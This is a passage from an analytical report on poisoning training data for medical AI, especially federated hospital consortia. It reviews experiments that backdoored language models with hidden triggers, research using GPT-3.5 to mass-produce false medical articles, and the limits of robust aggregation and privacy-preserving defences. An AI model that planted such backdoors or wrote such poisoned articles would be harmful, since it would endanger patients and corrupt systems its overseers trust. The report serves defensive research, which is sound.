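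They found much the same in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which is closer to what a hospital would do. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever a trigger appeared. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the dataset contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether it had 1,000 examples in total or 100,000. The formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples.

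The number needed still depends on how the training is done. In the GPT-3.5 tests, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. The order of the data also mattered, because when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning Llama 3.1, enough clean training afterwards almost eliminated the backdoor. This is mildly reassuring for a consortium, since a backdoor might fade once the hospital responsible corrects its records or leaves, although every round of training includes the false records until then.

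Souly and colleagues trained all these models in one place, on text. They did not test training on medical images or averaging updates from several sites.

### False medical articles

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied a different kind of poison, false medical articles that contained no trigger. They used GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 of these articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. The articles were written in the style of research papers and gave harmful advice about real drugs, procedures and diseases.

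Alber and colleagues first trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from the false articles. Even 0.5% is about 157 million tokens, but all 50,000 articles together contain only about 30 million, so each article must have appeared in the training data at least five times on average.

When the researchers made false text a much smaller share of the training data, 0.001%, harmful answers rose by 4.8% while scores on standard tests did not change, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. That share is about 520 articles in a training set of 31.4 billion tokens, or about 1,750 in the 104.7 billion tokens used for the larger models.

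Alber and colleagues therefore used more false documents than the 250 that gave Souly and colleagues a reliable backdoor, and got what looks like a weaker effect. The two outcomes are hard to compare, but one likely reason is that Alber and colleagues' training text also included plenty of correct writing about the same medical subjects, while nothing in Souly and colleagues' clean text contradicted the trigger. Because Alber and colleagues set the amount of false text as a share of the training text, their results don't show whether the number of false articles would have mattered more than the share.

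### The claim that 100 to 500 examples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues generalize the language-model result to medicine, stating that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise health-care AI systems regardless of dataset size. They apply this to image models and federated learning as well. They reason that a model usually goes through its training data three to five times, so 250 false examples give it 750 to 1,250 exposures however much clean data there is. This reasoning leaves out that the model also sees the correct examples again on each pass.

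Abtahi and colleagues support the rule with a table of attack results, but the studies it cites for imaging and federated learning do not establish it:

| Type of model | Poisoned examples | Claimed success | Study cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, the older standard design for images | 100–500 | 70–95% | *BadNets* (2019) |
| Vision transformer, a newer design for images | 200–400 | 65–85% | *Trojaning attack on neural networks* (2018) |
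| Language model fine-tuned by a federation | 250 | At least 60% | *Poisoning language models during instruction tuning* (2023) |

The *BadNets* experiments used handwritten digits and traffic signs, so they cannot show that a few hundred false images among a million medical scans would corrupt a model. The 2018 paper cannot have tested vision transformers, which researchers introduced in 2020. The 2023 paper is about T5, a language model trained in one place. According to Souly and colleagues, it showed that 100 poisoned examples could make T5 treat chosen phrases as negative. They add that neither this study nor similar ones tested how the attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data.

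A footnote to the table lists ten more references in an appendix without matching them to rows, so some of the figures may have better support there. The rule could also be right for some medical models. The 250 X-rays in a million in the pneumonia scenario are roughly 150 times the share that was enough in the largest language model. But the rule is still an extrapolation for medical imaging and federated learning.

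### Diluting 250 false records

Suppose 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 records, and an insider at hospital D falsifies 250. Abtahi and colleagues use the same figures as an example of poison too dilute for statistical checks to notice. The share looks very different from inside the hospital, or in a smaller consortium:

| | 50 hospitals | 5 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Records in total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
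| False share of D's own data | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Weight of D's update | 2% | 20% |
| False share of all data | 0.025% | 0.25% |

The false share of all the data equals the false share of D's data multiplied by the weight of D's update. If that overall share determines the harm, an insider in the larger consortium would have to falsify 2,500 records, an eighth of the hospital's archive, to do as much harm as 250 would in the smaller one.

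Whether results from ordinary training apply to a federation depends on what each hospital does between rounds. In the simplest case, D calculates a gradient for every record, averages them and takes one training step. If D has n records and the learning rate is η, its update is:

update = −η × (sum of D's gradients) / n

The coordinating centre then multiplies this update by D's share of the data, which is n/N if the consortium has N records in total. The n cancels:

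(n/N) × update = −η × (sum of D's gradients) / N

The hospitals' contributions add up to −η times the average gradient over all N records, the same step that ordinary training on the pooled records would take if it used every record at once. A false record has the same influence, 1/N, whichever hospital holds it, so federation neither strengthens nor weakens the poison. If the centre instead gives every hospital equal weight, a false record counts for more at a small hospital than at a large one.

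In real federations, each hospital usually takes many training steps before it sends an update, to reduce communication. From the second step onwards, D calculates its gradients on a model that only D's data have changed since the round began. Averaging the local models then no longer gives the same result as training on pooled data.

In a deliberately simple example, a single parameter controls the model's response to a backdoor trigger, from 0 (the trigger has no effect) to 1 (it always works). Only D's records contain the trigger, so training elsewhere doesn't change the parameter. Each local training step at D moves the parameter half the remaining distance to 1.

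With five equal hospitals, one local step takes D's copy to 0.5 and the average to 0.10, the same as one step of pooled training. After three local steps, D's copy is at 0.875 and the average is 0.175, compared with 0.27 after three steps of pooled training. The extra local steps help the attacker in each round, but less than the same number of pooled steps would. A real neural network could behave differently, because training at the other hospitals may erase the backdoor or make it easier to learn.

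### Backdoors and ordinary false labels

The same example suggests why both number and share could matter. If D takes one local step per round and nobody else's data involve the trigger, the parameter keeps rising towards 1. In a larger consortium it rises more slowly. An ordinary false label works differently, because other hospitals have correctly labelled records of the same disease. If training on those records moves the parameter towards 0 just as strongly, it settles at D's weight:

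| | 5 hospitals | 50 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor after 20 rounds | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Backdoor after 200 rounds | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Contradicted false labels after many rounds | 0.20 | 0.02 |

In this example, dilution delays a backdoor but permanently limits the effect of ordinary false labels. The German lung project's thousand rounds would be enough for the backdoor even with 50 hospitals. These figures are calculated from an invented parameter, so they are only a possible explanation for the experimental results.

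In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested both kinds of attack on the same simulated federation. Ten participants trained a model for 50 rounds to recognise simple drawings. In the backdoor attack, poisoned participants added a small white pattern to a fifth of their drawings and labelled those "donut". In the other attack, they labelled all their circles "donut" without changing the images.

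| Poisoned participants | Weight | Drawings with the pattern | Backdoor success | Share of all circles mislabelled | Circles misread as donuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 242 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 843 | 21.9% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 1,234 | 31.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 2,462 | 54.7% | 100% | 97.8% |

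The harm from false labels depended on the poisoned participants' share of the circles. Five poisoned participants with half the total weight did no measurable harm because they held only about a fifth of the circles. In the run with only three, the poisoned participants did some harm because they happened to hold most of the circles. A hospital that treats most of a consortium's patients with a rare disease could therefore badly damage the model's accuracy on that disease, even if the hospital's overall weight is small.

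The backdoor experiment is a direct counterexample to the rule of 100 to 500. One participant supplied 242 poisoned drawings, 2% of all the training data, and the backdoor's success rate barely rose above the rate without an attack. But the researchers kept most of the network fixed and trained only its last layer, which makes a backdoor harder to learn. They also stopped training while the success rate was still rising. With five poisoned participants, it rose from 27.3% to 31.3% in the last ten rounds, so longer training might have raised it much further.

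*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. Poisoned examples made up 10% of each affected participant's data. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when 10% of participants were affected, and more than 60% of the time when 40% were. In both experiments, however, adding affected participants raised both the number and the share of poisoned examples, so neither experiment shows which of the two made the backdoor work.

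A single threshold for false data seems unlikely to apply to every model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives different relationships between poisoned data and damage for different training conditions.

### Experiments on federated medical models

Only a few experiments resemble a hospital consortium. *Secure yet fragile* tested backdoors on three public image collections: organs on CT scans (OrganAMNIST), bowel tissue (PathMNIST) and kidney cells (TissueMNIST). The researchers divided each collection among five simulated participants, giving each a different dominant class of image, and did not use real hospital partitions. The attacker controls a participant's computer, but the paper does not report the number or share of poisoned images.

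The paper compares several training methods. Two of them are plain averaging and FedProx, which adds a penalty to keep each hospital's local model close to the shared one. The ranges below cover three strengths of attack:

| Images | Method | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy on clean images after attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | Plain averaging | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
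| Organs | FedProx | 76.1% | 60.7–65.3% | 41.0–50.2% |
| Bowel tissue | Plain averaging | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| Bowel tissue | FedProx | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 50.7–56.0% |
| Kidney cells | Plain averaging | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| Kidney cells | FedProx | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | 99.8–100% |

The near-perfect success rates under plain averaging are less impressive given the low accuracy on clean images. A bowel-tissue model whose accuracy fell from 84.7% to 18.7% would fail the simplest acceptance test. On the kidney cells, *Secure yet fragile* reports exactly 32.07% accuracy and 100% backdoor success at all three strengths, and the same figures for another training method. The most likely explanation is that these models gave the same answer for every image. Such a model would show 100% backdoor success for any trigger meant to produce that answer, even if it had not learned a backdoor.

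The FedProx result on bowel tissue is more worrying because the model lost no accuracy on clean images, yet the backdoor worked about half the time. The paper does not report how often the unpoisoned model gave the attacker's chosen answer to the same images, so part of that success may be ordinary error. Without the number of poisoned images used, the result also cannot show how many an insider would need.

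In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a model that turns a brain MRI into an artificial CT scan. Doctors can use the artificial scan to plan radiotherapy without giving the patient a separate CT. Three of the four training centres were institutions in the United States, Italy and Germany. The fourth centre's scans came from a public research competition, as did those of a fifth centre used only for testing. The researchers preserved real differences between hospitals by keeping each centre's patients together instead of artificially dividing one collection.

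In each test, they mixed random noise into all the training scans at one centre. At 100%, noise replaced the scans completely. They then measured the average error in Hounsfield units, the scale of density on a CT scan, where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. With no poisoning, the error at the outside centre was 107. With plain averaging and one poisoned centre, it was:

| Poisoned centre | Patients | Share of patients at training centres | 10% noise | 50% noise | 100% noise |
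|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 19% | 111 | 122 | 192 |
| B | 14 | 18% | 104 | 117 | 223 |
| C | 21 | 27% | 119 | 180 | 624 |
| D | 29 | 37% | 121 | 207 | 787 |

One corrupted hospital could ruin this model, and the two larger centres did far more damage than the two smaller ones. Raggio and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data each centre supplied. The result is consistent with the idea that a hospital's share of the data matters, but the evidence is weak because there were only four centres and their scanners differed. The larger centres also supplied a greater number of false scans, which could itself explain the difference.

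The lightest noise made little difference. Poisoning centre B at 10% gave a slightly lower error than no poisoning, presumably by chance. An error of 787 would be obvious to anyone who looked at the scans, but a slightly inaccurate density could go unnoticed and be used to calculate a radiation dose. Taking the median of the updates instead of their average prevented most of the damage from heavy noise but helped less consistently against light noise.

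The attack corrupted every scan at the centre, so the experiment does not show what an insider could do with a few false records. The attack also did not plant a backdoor, so there is no success rate to compare with the other experiments. Every centre had fewer than 30 patients, which makes a threshold of 100 to 500 false examples hard to apply. The model trains separately on the many slices in each scan, so that number of examples might come from hundreds of patients or only a few.

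### An experiment that would settle the question

To separate number from share, researchers would need to change one while holding the other constant. Three training runs with 20,000 records per hospital would be enough for a first answer:

| Run | Hospitals | False records at one hospital | False share of all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small consortium | 5 | 250 | 0.25% |
| Large consortium, same number | 50 | 250 | 0.025% |
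| Large consortium, same share | 50 | 2,500 | 0.25% |

If the harm depends on the number of false records, 250 should do about as much harm in the large consortium as in the small one, but if it depends on their share of the data, the large consortium should need 2,500. The researchers should repeat the runs with a backdoor and with ordinary false labels, since the answer may well differ between the two. They should also train a model on the pooled records for comparison, and vary the number of local training steps, to find out what federation itself changes.

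The runs would have to continue for hundreds of rounds, because a backdoor that seems to have failed after 50 rounds may still take hold later. The researchers should repeat each run several times and report accuracy on clean images, how often the attack succeeds and how often the same error occurs without an attack. The records should stay grouped by the hospital that produced them. Fifty hospitals with suitable data may be hard to find, but comparing five hospitals with 20 would still give a fourfold difference in dilution.

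A consortium could run a smaller experiment of this kind before its model reaches patients. One hospital would add a known number of false records to a copy of its training data. The partners would train a test model with that copy, then delete the model. They would learn roughly how many false records their own model can tolerate at their size and with their training settings.

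## Whether a coordinating centre can tell tampering from an unusual hospital

A consortium may know how many false records its model can tolerate but not whether one of its hospitals has exceeded that number, because the coordinating centre cannot inspect the records. The centre can look for a hospital whose updates differ from the rest, but an honest hospital with unusual patients will differ too.

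### Four rules for limiting outlying updates

Suppose five hospitals each send a value for one parameter, and the values are weighted equally. Three general hospitals send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a children's hospital sends 1.4. Somebody has tampered with the fifth hospital's value, which is 5.0. The four untampered values average 1.10, but the average of all five is 1.88, which is higher than any of those four.

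Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits this pull. The median rule sorts the values and takes the middle one, 1.1. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.17. The centre applies either rule to each parameter separately.

A norm limit shrinks the whole update if its norm, or overall size, is too large. The norm is the square root of the sum of the update's squared values. With a single parameter, it is the size of the number, so a limit of 2.0 would reduce an update of 5.0 to 2.0 and lower the average to 1.28.

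Krum chooses one hospital's update and discards the rest. The centre first decides how many bad hospitals, f, to withstand. It then scores each of the n updates by adding up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. With five hospitals and f = 1, it uses the two nearest. The value 1.0 is 0.1 away from both 0.9 and 1.1, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The children's hospital scores 0.25 and the tampered value 28.17. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, so the parameter becomes 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

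Krum assumes that n, the total number of hospitals, is greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of bad ones (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, *Hammer and Anvil*, 2025). It therefore needs at least five hospitals if one is bad, and seven if two are.

### When the tampering is moderate

A value of 5.0 is easy to spot. Suppose the tampered hospital sends 1.5 instead:

| Rule | Result with 5.0 | Result with 1.5 |
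|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.88 | 1.18 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Norm limit of 2.0 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The results for 1.5 are all close to the honest average of 1.10. But the centre still does not know that anyone has tampered with an update, and a small shift in the same direction every round can add up.

The centre could try to exclude the tampered update by rejecting any value more than a set distance from the median. The tampered value is 0.4 away and the children's hospital's value is 0.3 away, so a cut-off of 0.35 would separate them. But the centre could choose that number only if it already knew which hospital was honest. If a winter outbreak moved the children's hospital's value to 1.6 in the next round, the same cut-off would exclude it. If the tampered value were 1.3, any cut-off strict enough to reject it would also reject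 the children's hospital.

Rules that exclude no hospital can still leave an unusual one with little or no influence on the result. In the example with 5.0, the median would be 1.1 whether the children's hospital sent 1.2 or 3.0. Krum ignores the children's hospital's update altogether.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured this effect with no attacker present. They trained a model to read handwritten digits held by 20 simulated participants. In the uneven version, each digit was rarer than the one before, and the participants held different digits. They also tested a remedy called bucketing, in which the centre pairs the updates at random, averages each pair and applies the rule to those averages.

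| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, uneven data | Uneven data with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Karimireddy and colleagues explain that these models had learned only the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest, even though their accuracy was 80% or 90%. In a hospital consortium, the equivalent would be a model that recognises common diseases and misses rare ones.

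Bucketing helps because averaging two hospitals' updates makes an unusual one less extreme. If the centre pairs 0.9 with 1.4 and 1.0 with 5.0, leaving 1.1 by itself, the three results are 1.15, 3.0 and 1.1. Their median is 1.15, so the children's hospital now has some influence. But the tampered update now affects one of three values instead of one of five. A small consortium can't do much bucketing before tampering affects too large a share of the values, and Krum doesn't work with only three.

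Centred clipping did best. The centre starts with a guess at the right answer, such as the previous round's result, and caps each update's distance from that guess. With a guess of 1.1 and a limit of 0.5, the example with 5.0 gives 1.2. The centre has to choose the limit, and the right choice depends on how much the honest hospitals differ. The mathematical guarantee that Karimireddy and colleagues cite for this rule on its own covers at most one bad participant in ten, so it doesn't cover one bad hospital in five.

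### The limit that differences between hospitals impose

A better rule could not fully solve this problem. Suppose four hospitals send 1.0 and the fifth sends 1.5. If the fifth number is honest, the right answer is the average of all five, 1.1. If somebody has tampered with it, the right answer is 1.0. The centre receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. If the fifth hospital had sent 2.0, that minimum error would be 0.1.

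Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a general lower bound. In the worst case, no training method can guarantee an error smaller than

constant × δ × ζ²

where δ is the share of bad participants and ζ² measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ from one another. More computing power or more rounds of training will not reduce it. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a bound in a similar way, by constructing two problems that have different best models but look the same after robust aggregation. According to *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), no meaningful guarantee is possible at all unless there is some limit on how much honest participants differ.

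According to the formula, a consortium can reduce the error by including more hospitals or by making their data more alike. One bad hospital makes δ 0.20 in a consortium of five but 0.05 in a consortium of 20, so the larger group's error floor is a quarter as high if its hospitals are equally varied. Hospitals can reduce ζ² by agreeing on how to label scans and set up scanners, but they cannot remove the differences between their patients without giving up the variety they wanted.

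Large models are also an exception. If a neural network is big enough to fit every honest hospital's data at once, all the honest gradients shrink towards zero as training finishes, so the honest updates become more alike and a hostile one stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues think most realistic models are large enough for this. The condition may not hold for hospitals, because two of them could label almost identical scans differently, and no sensible model would fit both. The proof also concerns overall accuracy, so it does not rule out a backdoor.

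### Two filters tested with ten sites

Real tampering may be easier to find than the worst case that theory covers. The ASMR filter by Konstantin and colleagues excludes the sites whose updates point in the most unusual directions.

In the main tests, three of the ten sites were faulty. They added random noise to their updates, reversed the updates' direction or trained on defective images. In another test, four sites each had a 75% chance of sending a faulty update in any round, so the number of faulty updates varied between rounds.

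| Fault | Faulty updates caught | Honest updates excluded | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sites, random noise | 100% | 0.1% | 92.4% |
| Three sites, reversed direction | 100% | 0% | 93.2% |
| Three sites, defective images | 100% | 0% | 93.1% |
| Three sites, mixed faults | 95.6% | 0.6% | 90.0% |
| Changing number, mixed faults | 98.0% | 4.0% | 90.1% |

The last test shows the advantage of not having to know how many sites are faulty. Multi-Krum was set to exclude three sites every round, so it let at least one faulty update through whenever all four sites misbehaved, which would happen in about 32% of rounds. When the faulty updates were reversed, its final accuracy fell to 13.8%, while ASMR's was 93.1%.

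With about seven honest sites in each round, an honest-exclusion rate of 4% means that the filter wrongly excludes one every three or four rounds. The rate barely reflects the false alarms that ASMR would raise when all ten sites behaved well, because the chance of such a round was only 0.4%.

Because the sites had similar data, the experiment did not test a case like the children's hospital. Suppose the filter scores each hospital by how unusual its update is. Three general hospitals score 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, the children's hospital scores 1.10, and a hospital with a tampered update scores 1.15. ASMR excludes every site above the largest gap between scores. Here that gap is between 1.00 and 1.10, so ASMR would exclude both the children's hospital and the one with the tampered update. Konstantin and colleagues say tests on more varied data should come next.

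*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) proposes a filter called FeRA for detecting backdoors. Honest hospitals train on varied patients, so their models' internal responses to a set of images change in varied ways. A model learning a backdoor has to tie one trigger reliably to one answer, which makes those changes more uniform. FeRA therefore looks for models that vary unusually little, point away from the shared model and closely resemble another participant's. A separate check looks for unusually strong updates.

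The centre measures this by running every participant's model on 64 sample images. These do not have to be patients' scans or closely resemble the training data. When Obioma and colleagues used photographs of kinds of objects that were not in the training set, the filter still worked, though less well.

FeRA was tested with ten participants who all joined every round, as hospitals would, but on everyday photographs instead of medical images. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time. FeRA cut that to 0.9% when participants had similar data and 1.9% when their data were moderately uneven, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. In a separate test with 100 participants and extremely uneven data, three of the eight attacks still succeeded 13% to 19% of the time.

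FeRA cuts a suspect's influence to a tenth instead of excluding it. This seems sensible for hospitals, because its main filter could flag honest ones by chance. The filter marks half the participants as low in variation, half as poorly aligned and 40% as close to another participant. If those measures were unrelated, about 10% of honest participants would meet all three conditions. A specialist clinic whose patients are all alike might meet them more often. It would keep some influence, but if it lost nine-tenths every round, the shared model could still serve its patients badly.

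Fenaux and colleagues show that tampering adapted to a particular defence has defeated many published filters. They recommend that the centre filter out large deviations, then briefly retrain the combined model on a small clean dataset to remove what got through. Their best combinations of the two steps withstood every attack they tried. A consortium could retrain on carefully checked data from one trusted hospital. But if that is a general hospital, retraining could also erase some of what the model learned from the children's hospital.

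### False examples scattered across honest hospitals

All these filters rely on most hospitals' updates being clean. That is not the case if the false examples come from a source that many hospitals share, such as a labelling contractor or a public image collection. If the same false examples raised all five hospitals' values by 0.1, the median would also rise by 0.1, and no hospital would stand out.

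In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with language models that answer questions. They divided the training data among 25 honest participants and made 10% of each participant's examples false. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean left most of the backdoors working. Excluding a participant would not have helped much either, because it would have removed nine good examples for every false one and left the other participants' false examples in place.

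ProtegoFed looks for false examples instead of bad participants, in a single check before training starts:

1. Each participant calculates how each of its examples would change one small part of the model. It groups examples that would cause similar changes and sends the centre a summary of the largest group.
2. The centre compares the summaries, sets aside any that look out of place, and combines the rest into a picture of what clean data look like.
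3. Each participant uses this picture to regroup its own examples, then removes the ones that do not fit.

Participants share summaries, and no individual example leaves its owner. The check took about 13 seconds, found 92% to 100% of the false examples in the main tests, and reduced the backdoors' success to zero. Sharing summaries helped most when some participants had far more false data than others. Without the summaries, participants missed about half the false examples in the hardest setting.

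The check also removed good examples. In its worst result in the main tests, it found 92% of the false examples, but roughly a quarter of the examples it removed were good. For a hospital with 1,000 records, 100 of them false, that would mean removing about 92 false records and 30 good ones. Unusual patients would probably be overrepresented among those 30, so checking individual records raises the same problem as the children's hospital.

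A clinician inside the hospital, though, can open the 122 flagged records and decide which are wrong. The centre could never do this with a suspicious update. ProtegoFed would first have to work on medical images and ordinary false labels, and Zhao and colleagues tested it on neither. It also depends on each hospital running the check honestly, so an engineer who controls the training computer could ignore the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest using it alongside filters for malicious participants.

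### Testing one hospital's model on another's patients

A centre can also judge a strange update by its effect on patients elsewhere. Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and Nocera (2025), in *Privacy Preserving and Robust Aggregation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings*, have the centre test each participant's model separately on every class of image in the centre's own test set. They expect participants with uneven data to do well on different classes, so the centre identifies the class each model handles best and gives more influence to the parameters that matter for it. The method ignores the number of records a hospital reports, so a hospital gains nothing by exaggerating it. On standard image collections, the method was on average 5% to 20% more accurate than the usual methods and reduced the success of attacks.

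A coordinating centre may not have suitable patient data of its own. In that case, it could send hospital D's model to the other hospitals, which would test it on their own patients and return only the scores. The scores should cover separate groups of patients, because an honest specialist ought to be good at its speciality wherever the patients are. Suppose general hospital A tests three models and measures how many pneumonia cases they catch:

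| Model trained at | Adults at A | Children at A |
|---|---|---|
| A, a general hospital | 90% | 80% |
| E, a children's hospital | 70% | 92% |
| D, a general hospital | 62% | 60% |

If most of A's patients were adults, an average over all of them would make E look nearly as suspicious as D. The separate scores suggest that E is unusual and D is faulty. They do not show whether sabotage or a badly calibrated scanner caused D's fault, but they give the consortium a reason to ask D for an explanation.

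Five hospitals would need 20 of these tests to cover every pair, and 20 hospitals would need 380, so a consortium might run them only once every 50 rounds. Like other performance tests, they give unreliable scores when patient groups are small, and they can miss a backdoor. A dishonest hospital could also report false scores about a rival, but several other hospitals would have to agree before the centre believed them.

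The centre can also compare a hospital with its own history. Abtahi and colleagues suggest recording how often different models normally disagree at each institution and watching for changes, especially ones that affect a particular group of patients. A children's hospital would look unusual from the first round, but a general hospital that suddenly started to look unusual after 200 rounds would need explaining. This comparison cannot find false records that were there from the beginning.

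### How secure aggregation hides the outlier

Most of the methods above require the centre to see each hospital's update or model, which secure aggregation hides to protect patients' privacy.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 10. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B choose 7, A and C choose 4, and B and C choose 1.

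| Hospital | True update | Secret numbers | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 7 + 4 | 13 |
| B | 3 | − 7 + 1 | −3 |
| C | 10 | − 4 − 1 | 5 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the centre gets the correct sum of 15 and an average of 5. But it cannot tell that C's update was the largest. If it looked for an outlier among the values it received, it would probably suspect A. It could not use the median, Krum or either of the two filters on these values, because the secret numbers cause most of the differences between the values.

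The centre can still test the combined model, so it may detect a problem without learning which hospital caused it. As a compromise, a large consortium could divide its members into groups. With 20 hospitals in five groups of four, the centre would see five group averages and could take their median, much as in bucketing. Each hospital's update would stay hidden among four. Grouping does not work well for a consortium of five, because in a group of two, either hospital could subtract its own update from the total and learn the other's.

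Designs that split the filtering of encrypted updates among several servers, such as the one by Kasyap and colleagues, avoid this conflict but require more resources. Arazzi and colleagues consider heavy cryptography impractical for many federations.

### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

A hospital can also prove that its update is no larger than an agreed limit without revealing the update. Suppose the consortium allows whole numbers from 0 to 7. Each of these can be written as three binary digits, such as 010 for 2 and 011 for 3. Each hospital commits cryptographically to its three digits. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number hidden in the value it sent.

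Hospital C's update of 10 has four binary digits (1010), so C cannot produce a valid proof. It has to reduce the update to 7 or less, which lowers the total from 15 to at most 12. Real updates contain fractions and negative numbers, which the software first converts to whole numbers. For an update with millions of parameters, a hospital can prove that the sum of the squared values is below a limit, which is equivalent to limiting the norm.

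These proofs stop a hospital from overwhelming the others with one enormous update, while the centre learns almost nothing about that hospital's patients. They cannot distinguish the tampered 1.5 from the children's hospital's 1.4, because both are of ordinary size. The consortium also has to set the size limit without seeing how large honest updates usually are. It could estimate this in a trial run on public data, but an unusual hospital's real updates might be larger than those in the trial.

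### What privacy noise does to the evidence

Some consortia protect patients by adding random noise. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes versions in which each participant adds the noise before sending anything. The guarantee, called local differential privacy, is that changing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns very little about any one patient. A larger ε needs less noise but gives weaker protection.

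The noise makes moderate tampering harder to see. Suppose each of the five hospitals adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to its value. A tampered value of 5.0 would still stand out, but the centre could not reliably tell 1.5 from 1.4. Even the average of all five would typically be off by about 0.22, nearly three times the shift of 0.08 that the tampered 1.5 caused. The centre could average over many rounds to recover the pattern, but the model and the honest updates would change in the meantime.

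In two of the three methods that Wang and colleagues examine, the hospital's software limits how much any single record can change the model before it adds the noise. This limit reduces the effect of an extreme false record, but not of several hundred ordinary-looking ones. It also gives no protection if an insider who controls the training computer switches it off.

Where noise is added also affects what the centre can inspect. If the centre adds it after combining the updates, it can inspect them first, but the hospitals have to trust the centre with what it sees. If each hospital adds noise to its own update, the hospitals don't need that trust, but the noise hides evidence from the centre. Adding noise at each hospital also makes a failure harder to repair. Each round uses up part of a hospital's privacy allowance, and Wang and colleagues warn that participants who have none left cannot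 easily rejoin if poisoning ruins the model.

### Whether privacy law prevents the checks

A consortium can choose whether to use secure aggregation and noise, but it must follow privacy law. Abtahi and colleagues argue that the American health privacy law HIPAA and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) discourage hospitals from comparing patients' records, which lets poisoning go unnoticed for longer.

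The best example from Abtahi and colleagues is a hypothetical attack in which recruited people visit many clinics and give doctors false medical histories. The visits are real and the staff record them accurately, so no hospital would see anything wrong in its own files. Somebody would have to compare patients across clinics to notice that the histories matched. Abtahi and colleagues point out that a hospital needs a lawful reason to make this comparison, but only the comparison can produce the evidence that would justify it. They add that most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

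In the same discussion, however, they acknowledge that both laws permit processing for purposes such as health-care operations and legitimate security interests. HIPAA allows hospitals to use records for operations or research under conditions that can include ethics approval, removal of identifying details and data-use agreements. For the GDPR, they cite provisions on legitimate interests and public health. They conclude that the difficulties are "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

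That conclusion is more convincing than their broader claim that privacy law creates blind spots. They also cite the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions, but these concern decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Checking whether an old X-ray has the right label normally has no such effect on the patient. Public authorities cannot rely on the legitimate-interests provision when carrying out their official tasks, so many public hospitals in Europe would need another legal basis, such as a task in the public interest.

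Most of the checks a consortium needs do not require identifiable records to leave a hospital. A clinician can relabel a sample on site, and the hospital can run a partner's model on its own patients' data. Summaries need more care, since a count of four patients with a rare cancer could identify someone in a small town. The law is a more serious obstacle when hospitals want to match named patients with one another, as in the case of the false histories. Even then, the hospitals could ask for approval before training begins, when no one is under suspicion and a delay would not leave patients exposed to a faulty model.

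## Who is answerable in law for false training data

If nobody runs such checks, or the checks miss the tampering, false labels may go unnoticed until the model has harmed a patient. Suppose a technician at hospital C changes 250 pneumonia labels to "normal" before training. The five hospitals finish the model, and a company licenses it from the coordinating centre and sells it under its own name as a device for reading chest X-rays. Hospital D buys the device. The device classifies the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia as normal, a doctor sends the patient home, and the patient is later admitted to intensive care.

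The patient will want compensation, but most duties about training data are owed to a regulator, which can order corrections or impose fines but does not compensate anyone. Several of those duties have not yet taken effect.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

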